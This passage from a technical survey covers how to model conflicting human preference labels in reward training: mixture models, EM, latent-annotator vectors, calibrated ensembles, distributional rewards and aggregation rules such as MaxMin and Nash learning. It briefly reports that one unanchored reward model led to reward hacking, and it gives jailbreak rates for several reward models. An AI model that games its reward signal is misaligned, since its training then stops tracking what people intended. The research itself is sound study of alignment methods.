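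Pan and colleagues also tested whether a clear rule is enough to reproduce a particular labeler's choices. When they applied the rule to a labeler's own scores on each criterion in MultiPref, it contradicted that labeler's overall choice only 0.6% of the time. When they used the average scores of other labelers instead, it did so 28.8% of the time. Labelers can therefore agree on how to combine the criteria and still choose different winners because they score the responses differently on each one. Much of this disagreement may be ordinary noise between people who follow the same norm.

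#### Models that don't fully follow the text

The model may also respond to things other than the norm's meaning. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbering of a rubric's levels but kept each level's description. In all 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, the new scores, once converted back, agreed with the original scores no more than would be expected from the judges' own inconsistency. At least some of the judges were evidently reacting to the numbers.

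In other cases, a written rubric makes little difference. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had eight AI judges rank medical answers with and without a five-part rubric, and the two sets of rankings agreed on 91.5% of pairs. The rubric may have described what the judges already valued, but the result is a reason not to assume that a long list of criteria has changed a model's standard.

A norm that matches the labels helps. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), principles that models wrote for themselves barely improved their judgments. The researchers then kept only principles that had led GPT-4o to the correct label. With these, one model's score on a set of difficult chat comparisons rose from 64.0 to 68.0. Because the researchers used the correct labels to select the principles, the principles may have revealed some of the answers. Still, a developer can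 apply this idea to a pool by trying several descriptions of a source's norm on a few hundred of its pairs, keeping the one that best predicts the labels, and checking it on pairs not used to choose it.

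## Mixture and latent-annotator models when the norm was not recorded

To give each norm its own score, a developer must know which norm lies behind each label, and someone who inherits a merged file may not. Even a complete record of the sources doesn't identify the norm when annotators within one source apply different ones, as in Community Alignment, where an estimated 18% of annotators disagree with the rest about bullet points. The developer then has to infer the norms from the labels. How well this works depends mostly on how many labels the developer can trace to the same annotator.

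### Fitting several sets of scores at once

A mixture model assumes that each annotator belongs to one of $K$ unobserved types, and that each type has its own Bradley-Terry scores $r_k$. If type $k$ makes up a share $\eta_k$ of the annotators, the probability of all the labels from annotator $i$ is

$$P(\text{labels of } i) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \eta_k \prod_{j} \sigma\big(r_k(x_{ij},a_{ij}) - r_k(x_{ij},b_{ij})\big),$$

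where $a_{ij}$ is the response that the annotator preferred in comparison $j$ and $b_{ij}$ is the other one. The product runs over all of one person's labels because a person's type stays the same from one label to the next.

Suppose half the annotators in the lock example are helpfulness annotators and half are safety annotators, and an annotator of unknown type prefers the full instructions (A) to the partial answer (B). Helpfulness annotators make this choice 88.1% of the time and safety annotators 4.7% of the time, so this person is a helpfulness annotator with probability $0.881/(0.881+0.047)$, or 95%. If the same person also prefers A to the refusal (C), the odds that they are a helpfulness annotator rise to more than 7,000 to 1.

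This calculation uses scores that a developer doesn't have at the start. Expectation-maximization (EM) estimates the scores and the types together:

1. Choose starting scores that differ a little between the types. Types with identical scores would receive identical updates and never separate.
2. In the expectation step, compute the probability $\gamma_{ik}$ that annotator $i$ belongs to type $k$, using Bayes' rule with the current scores and shares.
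3. In the maximization step, set each share $\eta_k$ to the average of $\gamma_{ik}$ over all annotators. Then refit each type's scores to all the labels, with each label weighted by $\gamma_{ik}$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the fit stops improving.

Suppose every annotator labels all three pairs in the lock example. The algorithm starts with one type that puts gaps of 0.4 between neighboring responses in the order A, B, C, and another that puts the same gaps in the reverse order. An annotator who prefers A to B, B to C and A to C then has an 83% probability of belonging to the first type. After one refit, the gaps are about 0.9 for the first type and 1.0 for the second, and that probability rises to 98%. After another refit, the gaps are 1.7 and 2.1, approaching the true values of 2 and 3.

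EM never makes the fit worse from one round to the next, but it may converge to a local optimum, so developers usually run it from several starting points.

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, apply EM directly to language models. Their method, EM-DPO, trains one policy for each annotator type, and its maximization step is direct preference optimization with weighted labels. It assigns each annotator a probability of belonging to each type, so the labels of a person whose type is ambiguous help train several policies.

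EM-DPO assumes that an annotator's type is unrelated to the prompts they see. This is reasonable when one company assigns prompts at random, but it fails for pooled sources because safety labelers mostly see dangerous requests. The fitted safety type would have few labels on ordinary requests, so its scores there would be mostly extrapolation. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar found the same overlap problem in models that were given the norm behind every label.

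### When nobody knows who gave which label

Without annotator identities, EM must treat each label as coming from a different person, so it can't combine several labels to infer one person's type. With three responses, the labels provide only the win rates for the three pairs. These three numbers can't determine the five unknowns in a two-type model, which are two score gaps for each type and the share of annotators in the first type.

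| Responses to the same prompt | Win rates available | Unknowns with two types |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 5 | 10 | 9 |

In the equal lock pool, A beats B 46.4% of the time, B beats C 46.4% of the time, and A beats C 49.2% of the time. Two equally common types with gaps of 2 and 3 produce these rates. So does a population in which 55% of annotators rank the full instructions first with gaps of 0.95, and 45% rank the refusal first with gaps of 1.74. Even with unlimited labels on these three pairs, a developer could not determine which of these groups is larger or how strongly each feels.

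With five responses, the equations outnumber the unknowns for the first time, and the solution is usually unique. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* that, for five or more responses, the win rates determine a mixture of two Bradley-Terry types, except for the order of the types. The result is *generic*, meaning that exceptions exist but randomly chosen scores have zero probability of producing one. It also assumes only two types and exactly known win rates, so it doesn't establish how many labels a developer would need. Few datasets compare five responses to the same prompt.

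Chidambaram and colleagues reach a seemingly opposite conclusion, that single two-way choices cannot identify the types even with infinitely many users. Their proof uses a population in which half the people have exactly the opposite scores of the other half. Every pair then splits evenly, however strong people's preferences are. Such a population is among the rare exceptions to the theorem of Zhang and colleagues. The two results differ because Chidambaram and colleagues allow any distribution of preferences. Any population could then include a balanced group of opposites, which two-way choices would not distinguish from people choosing at random.

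#### Choosing the best of three

Chidambaram and colleagues propose asking each user to pick the best of three responses. Suppose half the users score three responses 2, 0 and −2, and the other half score them −2, 0 and 2. In two-way comparisons, every response wins half the time. In a three-way choice, 12% of users pick the response scored 0, whereas people choosing at random would pick it 33% of the time.

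The guarantee behind this proposal comes from a 2012 econometrics theorem by Fox and colleagues. It applies when each user's score is a weighted sum of known features of the response, with weights that differ between users. Under mild conditions, one three-way choice from each of infinitely many users determines the distribution of the weights. The theorem requires many different sets of three responses so that their features vary enough.

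Three *fixed* responses are not enough. Best-of-three choices among them provide only two independent frequencies for the five unknowns. Complete rankings provide five, but having as many equations as unknowns doesn't guarantee a unique solution. For two types, the theorems of Zhang and colleagues require at least four responses, both for choices from sets of three and for complete rankings.

The rankings in those theorems follow the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry by picking the best response, then the best of the rest, and so on. Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, had already proved that such mixtures are generically identifiable; their general theorem requires at least six responses. They also warned that anyone fitting these models must interpret the results very carefully, because a good fit doesn't guarantee a unique explanation.

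Linking labels by annotator is often easier than collecting rankings. If each annotator labels all three pairs in the lock example, there are eight possible answer patterns and seven independent frequencies, which are enough to determine two types that differ on every pair. For some purposes, the labels can concern different prompts. Shirali and colleagues' correction to direct preference optimization, for example, can use two such labels as long as the same person gave both.

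### Types that reflect style or noise

A mixture model divides annotators into types whether or not they follow different norms. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, separate three explanations for an even split between two responses. The annotators may hold stable, opposite preferences, each annotator may be choosing at random, or many may have no preference but pick a winner because the form requires one. Saravanan et al. prove that anonymous two-way labels reveal only the overall balance between the responses, so all three explanations fit an even split equally well.

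Asking the same annotator twice separates stable preferences from randomness. If $\tau$ is the variance between annotators in their average answer, with the two possible answers coded as +1 and −1, then

$$P(\text{two annotators disagree}) - P(\text{one annotator disagrees with themselves}) = \frac{\tau}{2}.$$

Two randomly chosen annotators from the equal lock pool would disagree about A against B 50% of the time, but one annotator asked twice would give different answers only 15% of the time. The 35-point difference comes from the two types of annotator. If everyone were flipping a coin, both rates would be 50%. Letting annotators abstain or declare a tie shows how many had no preference.

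Saravanan and colleagues tested this on artificial data designed to match their theory. For each pair, they tried to decide whether to average out noise, personalize the score, or ask for more information. With anonymous labels alone, they did little better than chance. They needed both repeated labels and abstentions to make all three decisions reliably. Repeated labels from real people are less reliable, because an annotator who remembers an earlier answer will seem more consistent than they are.

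Repeated labels also do not show whether a stable difference between annotators is a difference in norms. Someone who always clicks the response on the left, or always prefers bullet points, will give a repeated pair the same label if the layout stays the same. EM searches for the division that best predicts the labels, so a taste for bullet points that affects half of the pairs may influence the division more than a disagreement about safety that affects 3% of them. With two types, the developer could get a "long answers" type and a "short answers" type, each of which would still average over the safety conflict. Adding more types may expose that conflict, but leaves fewer labels for each type.

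A developer could test the method on data whose norms are known, for example by hiding which half of HH-RLHF each label came from, fitting two types, and checking whether they match the halves. A match would be encouraging but could also mean that the model had sorted the prompts by topic, so the developer should repeat the check on pairs labeled under both norms.

### A vector for each annotator

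A small number of types may be too crude for a large crowd. Latent-annotator models describe each person with a vector $z$, a short list of numbers inferred from their labels. The reward model $r(x,y,z)$ takes this vector as an extra input. Two people with similar preferences should get similar vectors, so the model can learn from both without putting them in the same group.

In variational preference learning (VPL), which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, one network reads a few of an annotator's labels and outputs a probability distribution $q$ over possible vectors. A second network uses a vector drawn from that distribution to score responses. Training maximizes

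$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid \text{labels})}\big[\log P(\text{labels} \mid z)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid \text{labels}) \,\|\, p(z)\big).$$

The first term rewards vectors that predict the annotator's choices. The second keeps the distribution close to a standard one, $p(z)$, so that the vector doesn't just encode a handful of labels. If the vector adds little to the predictions, the second term outweighs the first, and the model learns not to use the vector and returns to the pooled score.

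PAL, another 2024 method, models each annotator as a blend of a few shared prototypes. A new annotator needs only a few blending weights, so a small number of labels can be enough to estimate them. The few-shot model of Kobalczyk, Fanconi and colleagues uses a neural process, a network that combines any number of example choices into one summary of the user. It reached 97% accuracy with ten earlier choices, but the users were simulated and of two sharply different types, which made them easy to identify.

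### Small groups

Annotators with rare preferences are harder to fit, partly because the prior probability that any annotator belongs to a rare type is low. If only 3% of annotators in the lock example belong to the safety type, someone who prefers the partial answer to the full instructions has a 20% chance of being one of them. If they also prefer the refusal to the partial answer, the chance rises to 66%. If the types were equally common, the first label alone would give 89%. Fitting a rare type therefore takes more labels per person, and there are fewer people to supply them.

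Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PAFO*, used two datasets to measure how badly this affects models that infer a vector for each user. In Personal-LLM, the minority was the 15% of users whose preferences were least widely shared. In DSP, three minority types each made up 5% of users, and two larger types made up 25% and 60%. Group preference optimization (GPO) infers a user's preferences from example choices, as VPL does, while P-RLHF learns a separate vector for each user ID.

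| Method | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| VPL | 50.3% | 86.7% | 30.9% | 77.2% |
| GPO | 34.0% | 88.8% | 33.7% | 78.2% |
| P-RLHF | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| P-RLHF, minority labels weighted more | 73.3% | 90.1% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

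VPL was no better than an ordinary reward model for either group. On DSP, both VPL and GPO scored about 31–34% for minority users, well below the 50% that guessing would give. They were probably applying the majority's preferences to people who wanted the opposite. The overall accuracy of about 70% would not have revealed this.

PAFO starts with a P-RLHF model trained on everyone's labels, then fine-tunes a copy on each minority group's labels to make a specialist for that group. A final model learns from the original labels and from the score gaps given by the specialist for each user's group. Its inputs include the user's ID and past choices but not their group, so it can be used without knowing the group.

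The final model improved on P-RLHF for both groups in both datasets, but a 16-point gap between minority and majority users remained on Personal-LLM. A specialist trained further on minority labels reached 86.7% for minority users on that dataset, but only 74.5% for the majority. Simply giving minority labels more weight produced much of PAFO's gain for minority users, but somewhat lowered performance for the majority on DSP.

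PAFO needs to know during training which users belong to a minority, and a developer whose dataset doesn't record labeling norms lacks this information. The developer could use groups found by EM, but EM is least reliable for minority users. A more realistic approach would be to identify a few members of a suspected minority by hand and collect more labels from them.

### Ensembles that match the vote shares

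Halpern, Micha and colleagues, in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), avoid annotator identities altogether and don't try to recover real groups. They train an ensemble, a set of reward models with weights that sum to 1, and treat each model's ranking as a vote. The ensemble is *pairwise calibrated* if the weighted share of models that prefer a response equals the share of people who prefer it. They measure the error as

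$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\hat p(x,a,b) - p(x,a,b)\big)^2\Big],$$

where $p$ is the share of annotators who prefer $a$ to $b$ and $\hat p$ is the share of the ensemble that does.

For the equal lock pool, an ensemble of two models comes within 2.2 percentage points of the vote share on every pair if one model ranks the responses A, B, C with a weight of 47% and the other ranks them C, B, A with a weight of 53%. The ensemble keeps both conflicting rankings, while the pooled score puts all three responses at nearly the same level.

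Halpern and colleagues prove that small ensembles can work in general. If we draw $k$ annotators at random and give each one a reward model that matches their preferences, the average squared error is at most $1/(4k)$. With 25 models, the typical error is therefore at most 10 percentage points, however many annotators there are. But finding those models from vote shares is difficult. Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm can do it quickly for every large problem.

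Training adds one model at a time and adjusts all the weights after each addition. The first model fits the vote shares, and each later model fits the errors that remain. On MultiPref, HelpSteer2, PersonalLLM and a set of Reddit summaries, an ensemble of two to four models had a lower error than any single model could achieve by predicting the same vote for everybody. The gains tapered off at about six models.

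That comparison is less demanding than it sounds. If 70% of people prefer a response, a single vote can only estimate that share as 0% or 100%, but an ordinary Bradley-Terry model can predict 70%. In the lock example, the pooled score's predictions were off by only about two points. The advantage of an ensemble is that its members can rank responses in opposite orders, so each can train a different policy.

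The ensemble's members don't necessarily represent actual groups of people. If votes split evenly on every pair, an ensemble containing the rankings A > B > C and C > B > A fits them as well as one containing B > A > C and C > A > B. A model trained on the errors of earlier ones may also be more of a correction than a coherent point of view. Halpern and colleagues accept that nobody can recover the true groups from vote shares, and they doubt that stable groups exist for many questions, since people with the same background often disagree.

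The method also needs several annotators per pair. The four datasets averaged between 3.5 and 10, but HH-RLHF and many other sources in a typical pool have one.

### A distribution of scores for each response

Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed alongside their Borda theorem, works with one anonymous label per pair. Instead of a single score, the model gives each response a distribution of scores, intended to show how its value varies with the hidden context. In the mean-and-variance version, the distribution is normal with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, and the loss for a pair in which $a$ won is

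$$-\log \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(a)-\mu(b)}{\sqrt{s(a)^2+s(b)^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A categorical version instead assigns probabilities to a fixed set of possible scores, so it can represent a response that some labelers love and others hate.

The model can't learn the standard deviations from an even split on one pair, because it predicts 50% whenever the two means are equal, however large the standard deviations are. It has to learn them from other comparisons. If a response often loses to bad alternatives but also often beats good ones, a large standard deviation explains this better than a middling mean alone.

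#### Measuring hidden context

To estimate how much hidden context affects a dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues compute the share of the variation in scores that the prompt and response explain:

$$r^2 = \frac{\operatorname{Var}[\mu]}{\operatorname{Var}[\mu] + \mathbb{E}[s^2]}.$$

| Training labels from HH-RLHF | $r^2$, mean and variance | $r^2$, categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.89 | 0.63 |
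| Harmlessness | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

In both versions, $r^2$ was lowest when the labels came from both halves, as expected if mixing two norms adds hidden context. The two versions give very different values for the same data, so the values are useful only for comparison.

Even as a comparison, $r^2$ has a weakness on datasets like HH-RLHF. Labelers compare only responses to the same prompt, so adding 5 points to the score of every response to one prompt would not change any prediction, but it would change the variance of $\mu$ across the dataset, and therefore $r^2$. The labels don't determine these offsets, which depend on how the network generalizes. A low $r^2$ is therefore a reason to look for conflict, but it doesn't measure how much there is.

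The individual distributions are approximate too, because the loss treats the scores of two responses as independent even though the same norm affects both. Suppose the labelers in the lock example never make mistakes. A and C would each win half the time in the equal pool, but independent draws from their true scores (3 or −3 for A, −1 or 3 for C) would favor A only 37.5% of the time, counting ties as half. To match the labels, the model has to learn distributions that differ from the true ones.

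#### Scoring by the worst case

The spread can also make the score more cautious. Siththaranjan and colleagues ranked responses by the 1% quantile of their distributions, which is about $\mu - 2.33s$ for a normal distribution. In the lock example, ranking each response by the lower of its two scores has a similar effect. The full instructions get −3, the partial answer 0 and the refusal −1, so the partial answer wins, which never happens under the ordinary pooled score.

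| Model trained on both halves of HH-RLHF | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

When responses were ranked by mean score, both distributional models favored jailbroken responses more often than the ordinary model did. Ranking cautiously instead brought both models' jailbreak rates below the ordinary model's. The categorical model improved most, with its rate falling from 32.1% to 13.4% and no loss of helpfulness accuracy, even though its training data didn't identify which labels were about safety. The model trained only on harmlessness labels had a rate of 3.7%, so a developer who knows the source of each label can protect against jailbreaks more effectively.

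Caution penalizes every kind of disagreement. A joke that some labelers enjoy and others dislike loses points just as a dangerous answer does. The refusal in the lock example also loses points, because the helpfulness labelers dislike it. Whether caution improves safety therefore depends on which responses labelers disagree about most.

### Anchors for the variance

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines why the variance is hard to learn from pairs. If the first response's mean reward is higher by 1 and the combined standard deviation is 1, the first response should win 84% of the time. A difference of 10 with a standard deviation of 10 gives the same prediction. Multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number never changes the fit, so the labels don't determine the absolute size of the disagreement.

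A single multiplier for the whole dataset would do little harm, since it leaves $r^2$ and the cautious ranking unchanged. But because labelers compare responses only within a prompt, each prompt can have its own multiplier. The estimated disagreement could then be strong on one prompt and weak on another without any support from the labels.

Fang and colleagues solve this with two *anchors*, fixed quality thresholds $\tau_1 < \tau_2$ that apply to every response. Each response in an extra dataset has a label for whether it reaches each threshold, which amounts to grading it bad, normal or good. If the probabilities of reaching the thresholds are $q_1$ and $q_2$, then

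$$s = \frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{\Phi^{-1}(q_1)-\Phi^{-1}(q_2)}, \qquad \mu = \tau_1 + s\,\Phi^{-1}(q_1).$$

Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and a response reaches the lower one 84% of the time and the upper one 50% of the time. Its mean and standard deviation are then both 1. If it reached the lower threshold only 69% of the time, its mean would still be 1 but its standard deviation would be 2. One threshold would not be enough to determine both values, because it gives one equation for two unknowns.

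The reward models were trained on four datasets with several annotators per pair. With a 3-billion-parameter model and MultiPref's labels, the Bradley-Terry model scored 71.7% on RewardBench, the normal-distribution model without anchors scored 73.2%, and the three anchored versions scored 78.4% to 82.1%. With HelpSteer3's labels, Bradley-Terry scored 79.4% and the anchored versions scored 79.9% to 83.8%. The anchored models also did better in reinforcement learning, where the version without anchors soon led to reward hacking. Picking responses by a low quantile gave better results than picking by the mean.

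The gains may not come from measuring human disagreement. Existing datasets rarely include grades for single responses, so Fang and colleagues took the anchor labels from a Skywork reward model or from DeepSeek language models acting as judges. These labels add a new norm and extra information about quality, which could raise benchmark scores even if the variance were useless. When the researchers trained on MultiPref and tested on Arena votes, the version anchored by DeepSeek's smaller model scored 58.2%, slightly below the Bradley-Terry model's 59.3%.

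The anchor labels also give each response one fixed grade from an outside model. The proof requires grades that vary as people's opinions of the response do, and a fixed grade contains no information about whether people disagree. For a pool with unrecorded norms, the anchors should come from several people grading the same responses, with a record of who gave each grade. Even a few hundred such responses would show whether the model's high-variance responses are the ones that divide people.

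## Turning several scores back into one training signal

A developer may now have a separate score for each norm or for each inferred type of annotator. Reinforcement learning still needs one number per response, so someone has to decide how to trade the norms off. When datasets are pooled, the number of labels from each source sets that trade-off. Keeping the scores separate postpones the decision until after reward training and makes it visible, so other people can question it. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) describes this as separating the statistical task of learning preferences from the normative choice of how to combine them.

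### Four rules applied to the lock example

In the lock example, the full instructions (A) score 3 for helpfulness and −3 for safety, the partial answer (B) scores 1 and 0, and the refusal (C) scores −1 and 3.

| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal average | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | C |
| Average with 80% weight on helpfulness | 1.8 | 0.8 | −0.2 | A |
| Worst case (the lower of the two scores) | −3 | 0 | −1 | B |
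| Most helpful response with a safety score of at least 0 | excluded | 1 | −1 | B |

Most developers use a weighted sum, which *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) calls a standard approach. No choice of weights gives the partial answer the highest total on its own, because both of its scores lie exactly halfway between those of the other two responses. It can only tie with them, which happens when helpfulness has a weight of 60%. A developer who wants the reward to favor compromises like this one needs a rule other than a weighted sum.

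### Comparing scores across sources

Each rule depends on comparing scores across sources, but Bradley-Terry training doesn't guarantee that those comparisons are meaningful. Each source's zero point is arbitrary, and the gaps between its scores reflect how consistently its labelers chose. If the helpfulness labelers kept the same norm but made fewer mistakes, the gaps between their scores could double.

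The table shows which response wins after such changes.

| Rule | Original scores | Helpfulness doubled | 2 added to helpfulness | 5 added to safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal average | C | A | C | C |
| 80% weight on helpfulness | A | A | A | A |
| Worst case | B | B | C | A |
| Safety threshold of 0 | B | B | B | A |
| Product of gains over each source's lowest score | B | B | B | B |

The zero points don't affect which response has the highest average, but averaging treats a gap of 1 as equally important in both sources. So if the helpfulness labelers were more careful, the full instructions would win instead of the refusal. *Policy Aggregation* (2024) raises this objection to adding up rewards and recommends methods whose results don't depend on how each person's rewards are scaled.

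The main argument for a sum comes from a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If individual and social preferences over uncertain outcomes all follow the standard axioms of expected utility, and society prefers any outcome everyone prefers, then society's utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities, as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) presents a version that also treats people symmetrically, which makes the weights equal. But the theorem doesn't provide a way to put two people's utilities on the same scale. Symmetry is also less compelling for labeling norms, since instruction sheets don't have equal moral standing as people do.

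The worst-case rule compares the levels of the scores, so it needs a common zero point as well as a common scale. Shifting the arbitrary zero points can make any of the three responses win. The threshold rule avoids comparing helpfulness with safety, but it still needs a meaningful zero on the safety scale. People can set that zero by judging each response on its own as acceptable or not, just as graded anchors fixed the scale in the variance models.

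The last row of the table uses Nash welfare, which multiplies the sources' gains over a baseline. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) lists Nash welfare among the rules that rescaling doesn't affect. In bargaining theory, the baseline is what each side gets if negotiations fail. Preference datasets have no obvious equivalent, and a different baseline can change the result. If the helpfulness baseline were −5 instead of −1, the refusal would win with 4 × 6 = 24, against 6 × 3 = 18 for the partial answer.

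#### Normalizing before or after adding

Many developers normalize the scores before combining them. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) rescales each stakeholder's preference weights to the same length before averaging, and notes that other normalizations are possible. If we rescale each source in the lock example to run from 0 to 1, all three responses average 0.5, which shows that the refusal had won the equally weighted average only because the safety source had wider gaps between its scores.

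The order in which rewards are added and normalized can also matter. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, samples several responses to a prompt and normalizes their rewards within the group. Developers with several rewards usually add them before normalizing. *GDPO* (2026) points out that this loses information. With two yes-or-no rewards and two responses, totals of 0 and 1 produce the same training signal as totals of 0 and 2, even though earning both rewards is better than earning one. GDPO therefore normalizes each reward separately, then adds the results.

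For a group containing A, B and C, adding the helpfulness and safety scores before normalizing them pushes the policy toward the refusal. GDPO normalizes each score before adding, and the two then cancel exactly, so the prompt gives the policy no signal. Changing the order to improve training can therefore also change how the policy resolves a conflict between norms.

### Rules that a policy meets only on average

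Developers often apply these rules to a policy's average scores instead of to each response. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) notes that safety methods for RLHF typically limit the expected cost of the policy's responses, which is only one statistic of the cost distribution.

In the lock example, a policy that gives full instructions half the time and refuses half the time has an average helpfulness of 1 and an average safety of 0, the same as a policy that always gives the partial answer. So does a starting model that gives all three responses equally often. That model already meets a threshold of 0 for average safety, and no policy that meets the threshold is more helpful on average. Training could therefore leave the model giving full instructions a third of the time, although applying the same threshold to each response would exclude them.

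### MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, applied the worst-case rule to groups of annotators. They first proved what they call an impossibility result for training on a single pooled reward. For each group $u$, they compare the pooled policy with the best policy for that group alone, judged by the group's own reward and the usual KL penalty. The difference is at least

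$$\frac{\lambda}{64\,\eta^2 L}\cdot\frac{\varepsilon\,(1-w_u)}{D^2}.$$

Here $w_u$ is the group's share of the labels, $\eta$ is the strength of the KL penalty, and $\lambda$, $L$ and $D$ are constants that depend on the features and the policy. With two groups, $\varepsilon$ is the total variation distance between their preferences. For a single pair of responses, this is the difference between the rates at which the two groups choose the first response. With more groups, $\varepsilon$ measures how much the group differs from the others.

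The proof starts from the fact that pooled training averages the groups' win rates. The smaller a group's share and the more unusual its preferences, the further the pooled reward must be from the group's own. Different rewards then lead to different policies. The published proof sketch squares the difference in rewards, so $\varepsilon(1-w_u)$ may need to be squared too, but the gap would still be positive.

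"Impossibility" is a strong word for this result, because the benchmark is a policy made for one group. When groups want different responses, no single policy can match every group's ideal, even if it learns from several rewards. The theorem shows that pooling makes the policy worse for minorities. It does not show that another way of training a single policy would avoid this.

#### The algorithm

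The training method has three steps:

1. Use EM to sort the annotators into groups and fit a reward model to each, placing every person entirely in one group.
2. Calculate each group's average score under the current policy.
3. Update the policy to raise the lowest average, with a KL penalty, and return to step 2.

In the lock example, the lower of the two average scores is highest when helpfulness and safety both average 0.6. Many policies achieve this. If the starting model gives all three responses equally often, the policy closest to it gives full instructions 24% of the time, the partial answer 32% and the refusal 44%. Maximizing the lower average therefore doesn't rule out full instructions, the response that the safety norm ranks last.

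#### The experiments

The first experiment used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write movie reviews. In the training data, 80% of the simulated annotators preferred positive reviews and 20% preferred short ones. A policy trained on one pooled reward wrote positive but long reviews, while the MaxMin policy wrote reviews that were both positive and fairly short. These two preferences are compatible, so the experiment didn't test what happens when satisfying one group means failing the other.

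The larger experiment used Tulu 2, a 7-billion-parameter model, with GPT-4 simulating users who had conflicting preferences. EM assigned every user to the correct group after four rounds. Chakraborty and colleagues then measured how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, favored the trained policy over the original model. The table shows the results for one pair of groups.

| Training | Reward accuracy, majority | Reward accuracy, minority | Policy win rate, majority | Policy win rate, minority |
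|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward, groups 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| One reward, groups 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| One reward, groups 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 54.8% | 48.0% |
| One reward, groups 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| MaxMin | – | – | 57.5% | 60.0% |

Even a 2:1 imbalance lowered the single reward model's accuracy for the minority to below 50%. The policy results are less certain because the test used only 50 prompts, which gives each win rate a margin of error of about 14 points. Still, the minority's win rate fell to 45–46% at 10:1 in all three pairs of groups tested. MaxMin apparently learned from evenly split groups, so the fairest comparison is with the single reward model's results at 1:1. In one pair, MaxMin's advantage over those results was 8 points for one group and 1.5 for the other. Its advantage was smaller in the other two pairs.

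*APPA* (2026) compared several ways of combining group rewards, using survey questions from eight countries. The worst-case rule, which always trains on the lowest score, treated the groups fairly evenly, but the worst-off group did better when the weights on all the groups adapted during training. Updating on one group at a time may miss what the policy could learn from the others.

### Distortion

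Some researchers accept average utility as the goal and measure how much of it ordinary RLHF loses. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that each person values every response between 0 and 1, and chooses between two responses according to a Bradley-Terry model with temperature $\beta$. They define a method's distortion as

$$\text{distortion} = \max_{\text{populations}} \frac{\text{best achievable average utility}}{\text{average utility of the trained policy}}.$$

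A distortion of 1 would be perfect. A distortion of 2 means the policy always achieves at least half of the best possible average.

Some loss is unavoidable. Take $\beta = 4.6$, which means that people choose a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 about 99% of the time. Suppose 19% of people value one particular response at 1 and all others at 0, while the remaining 81% value it at 0 and all others at 0.1. That response wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, as do all the others. Yet its average utility is 0.19, and the average utility of each of the others is 0.08. With many responses and one anonymous label per person, no method can find the special one. Gölz and colleagues prove that every method then has a distortion of at least

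$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}},$$

which is about 2.34 when $\beta = 4.6$.

#### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback achieves this limit exactly. It skips the scores and works with a model of the win rates between pairs of responses. Training looks for a policy $\pi$ whose responses do as well as possible against the toughest rival policy $\pi'$:

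$$\max_\pi \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

In practice, training compares the policy's outputs with those of other versions of itself. The solution is a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against every other allowed policy, including the one with the highest average utility, so its average utility can't be too far below the highest.

In the equal lock pool, most labels favor the refusal over each alternative, so Nash learning without a KL penalty always refuses. When helpfulness labels make up 52% of the pool, the majorities form a cycle, and the policy gives full instructions 38% of the time, the partial answer 24% and the refusal 38%. Halpern and colleagues see this randomness as an advantage because it preserves a disagreement that a ranking would have to settle arbitrarily. It works badly for safety, though, because someone who asked five times would have a 91% chance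 of getting the full instructions at least once.

Low distortion also doesn't guarantee the best average in every case. At a helpfulness share of 55%, Nash learning always gives full instructions, while an average of the sources' scores weighted by share would still favor the refusal.

#### Where RLHF loses more

If the policy can move any distance from the starting model, RLHF's distortion is at most the square of the limit above, or about 5.5 when $\beta = 4.6$. For large $\beta$, its worst-case distortion is at least about $\beta$, twice that of Nash learning. If a KL constraint keeps the policy near the starting model, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with $\beta$, while that of Nash learning stays the same. If the two responses in each pair aren't drawn independently, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit.

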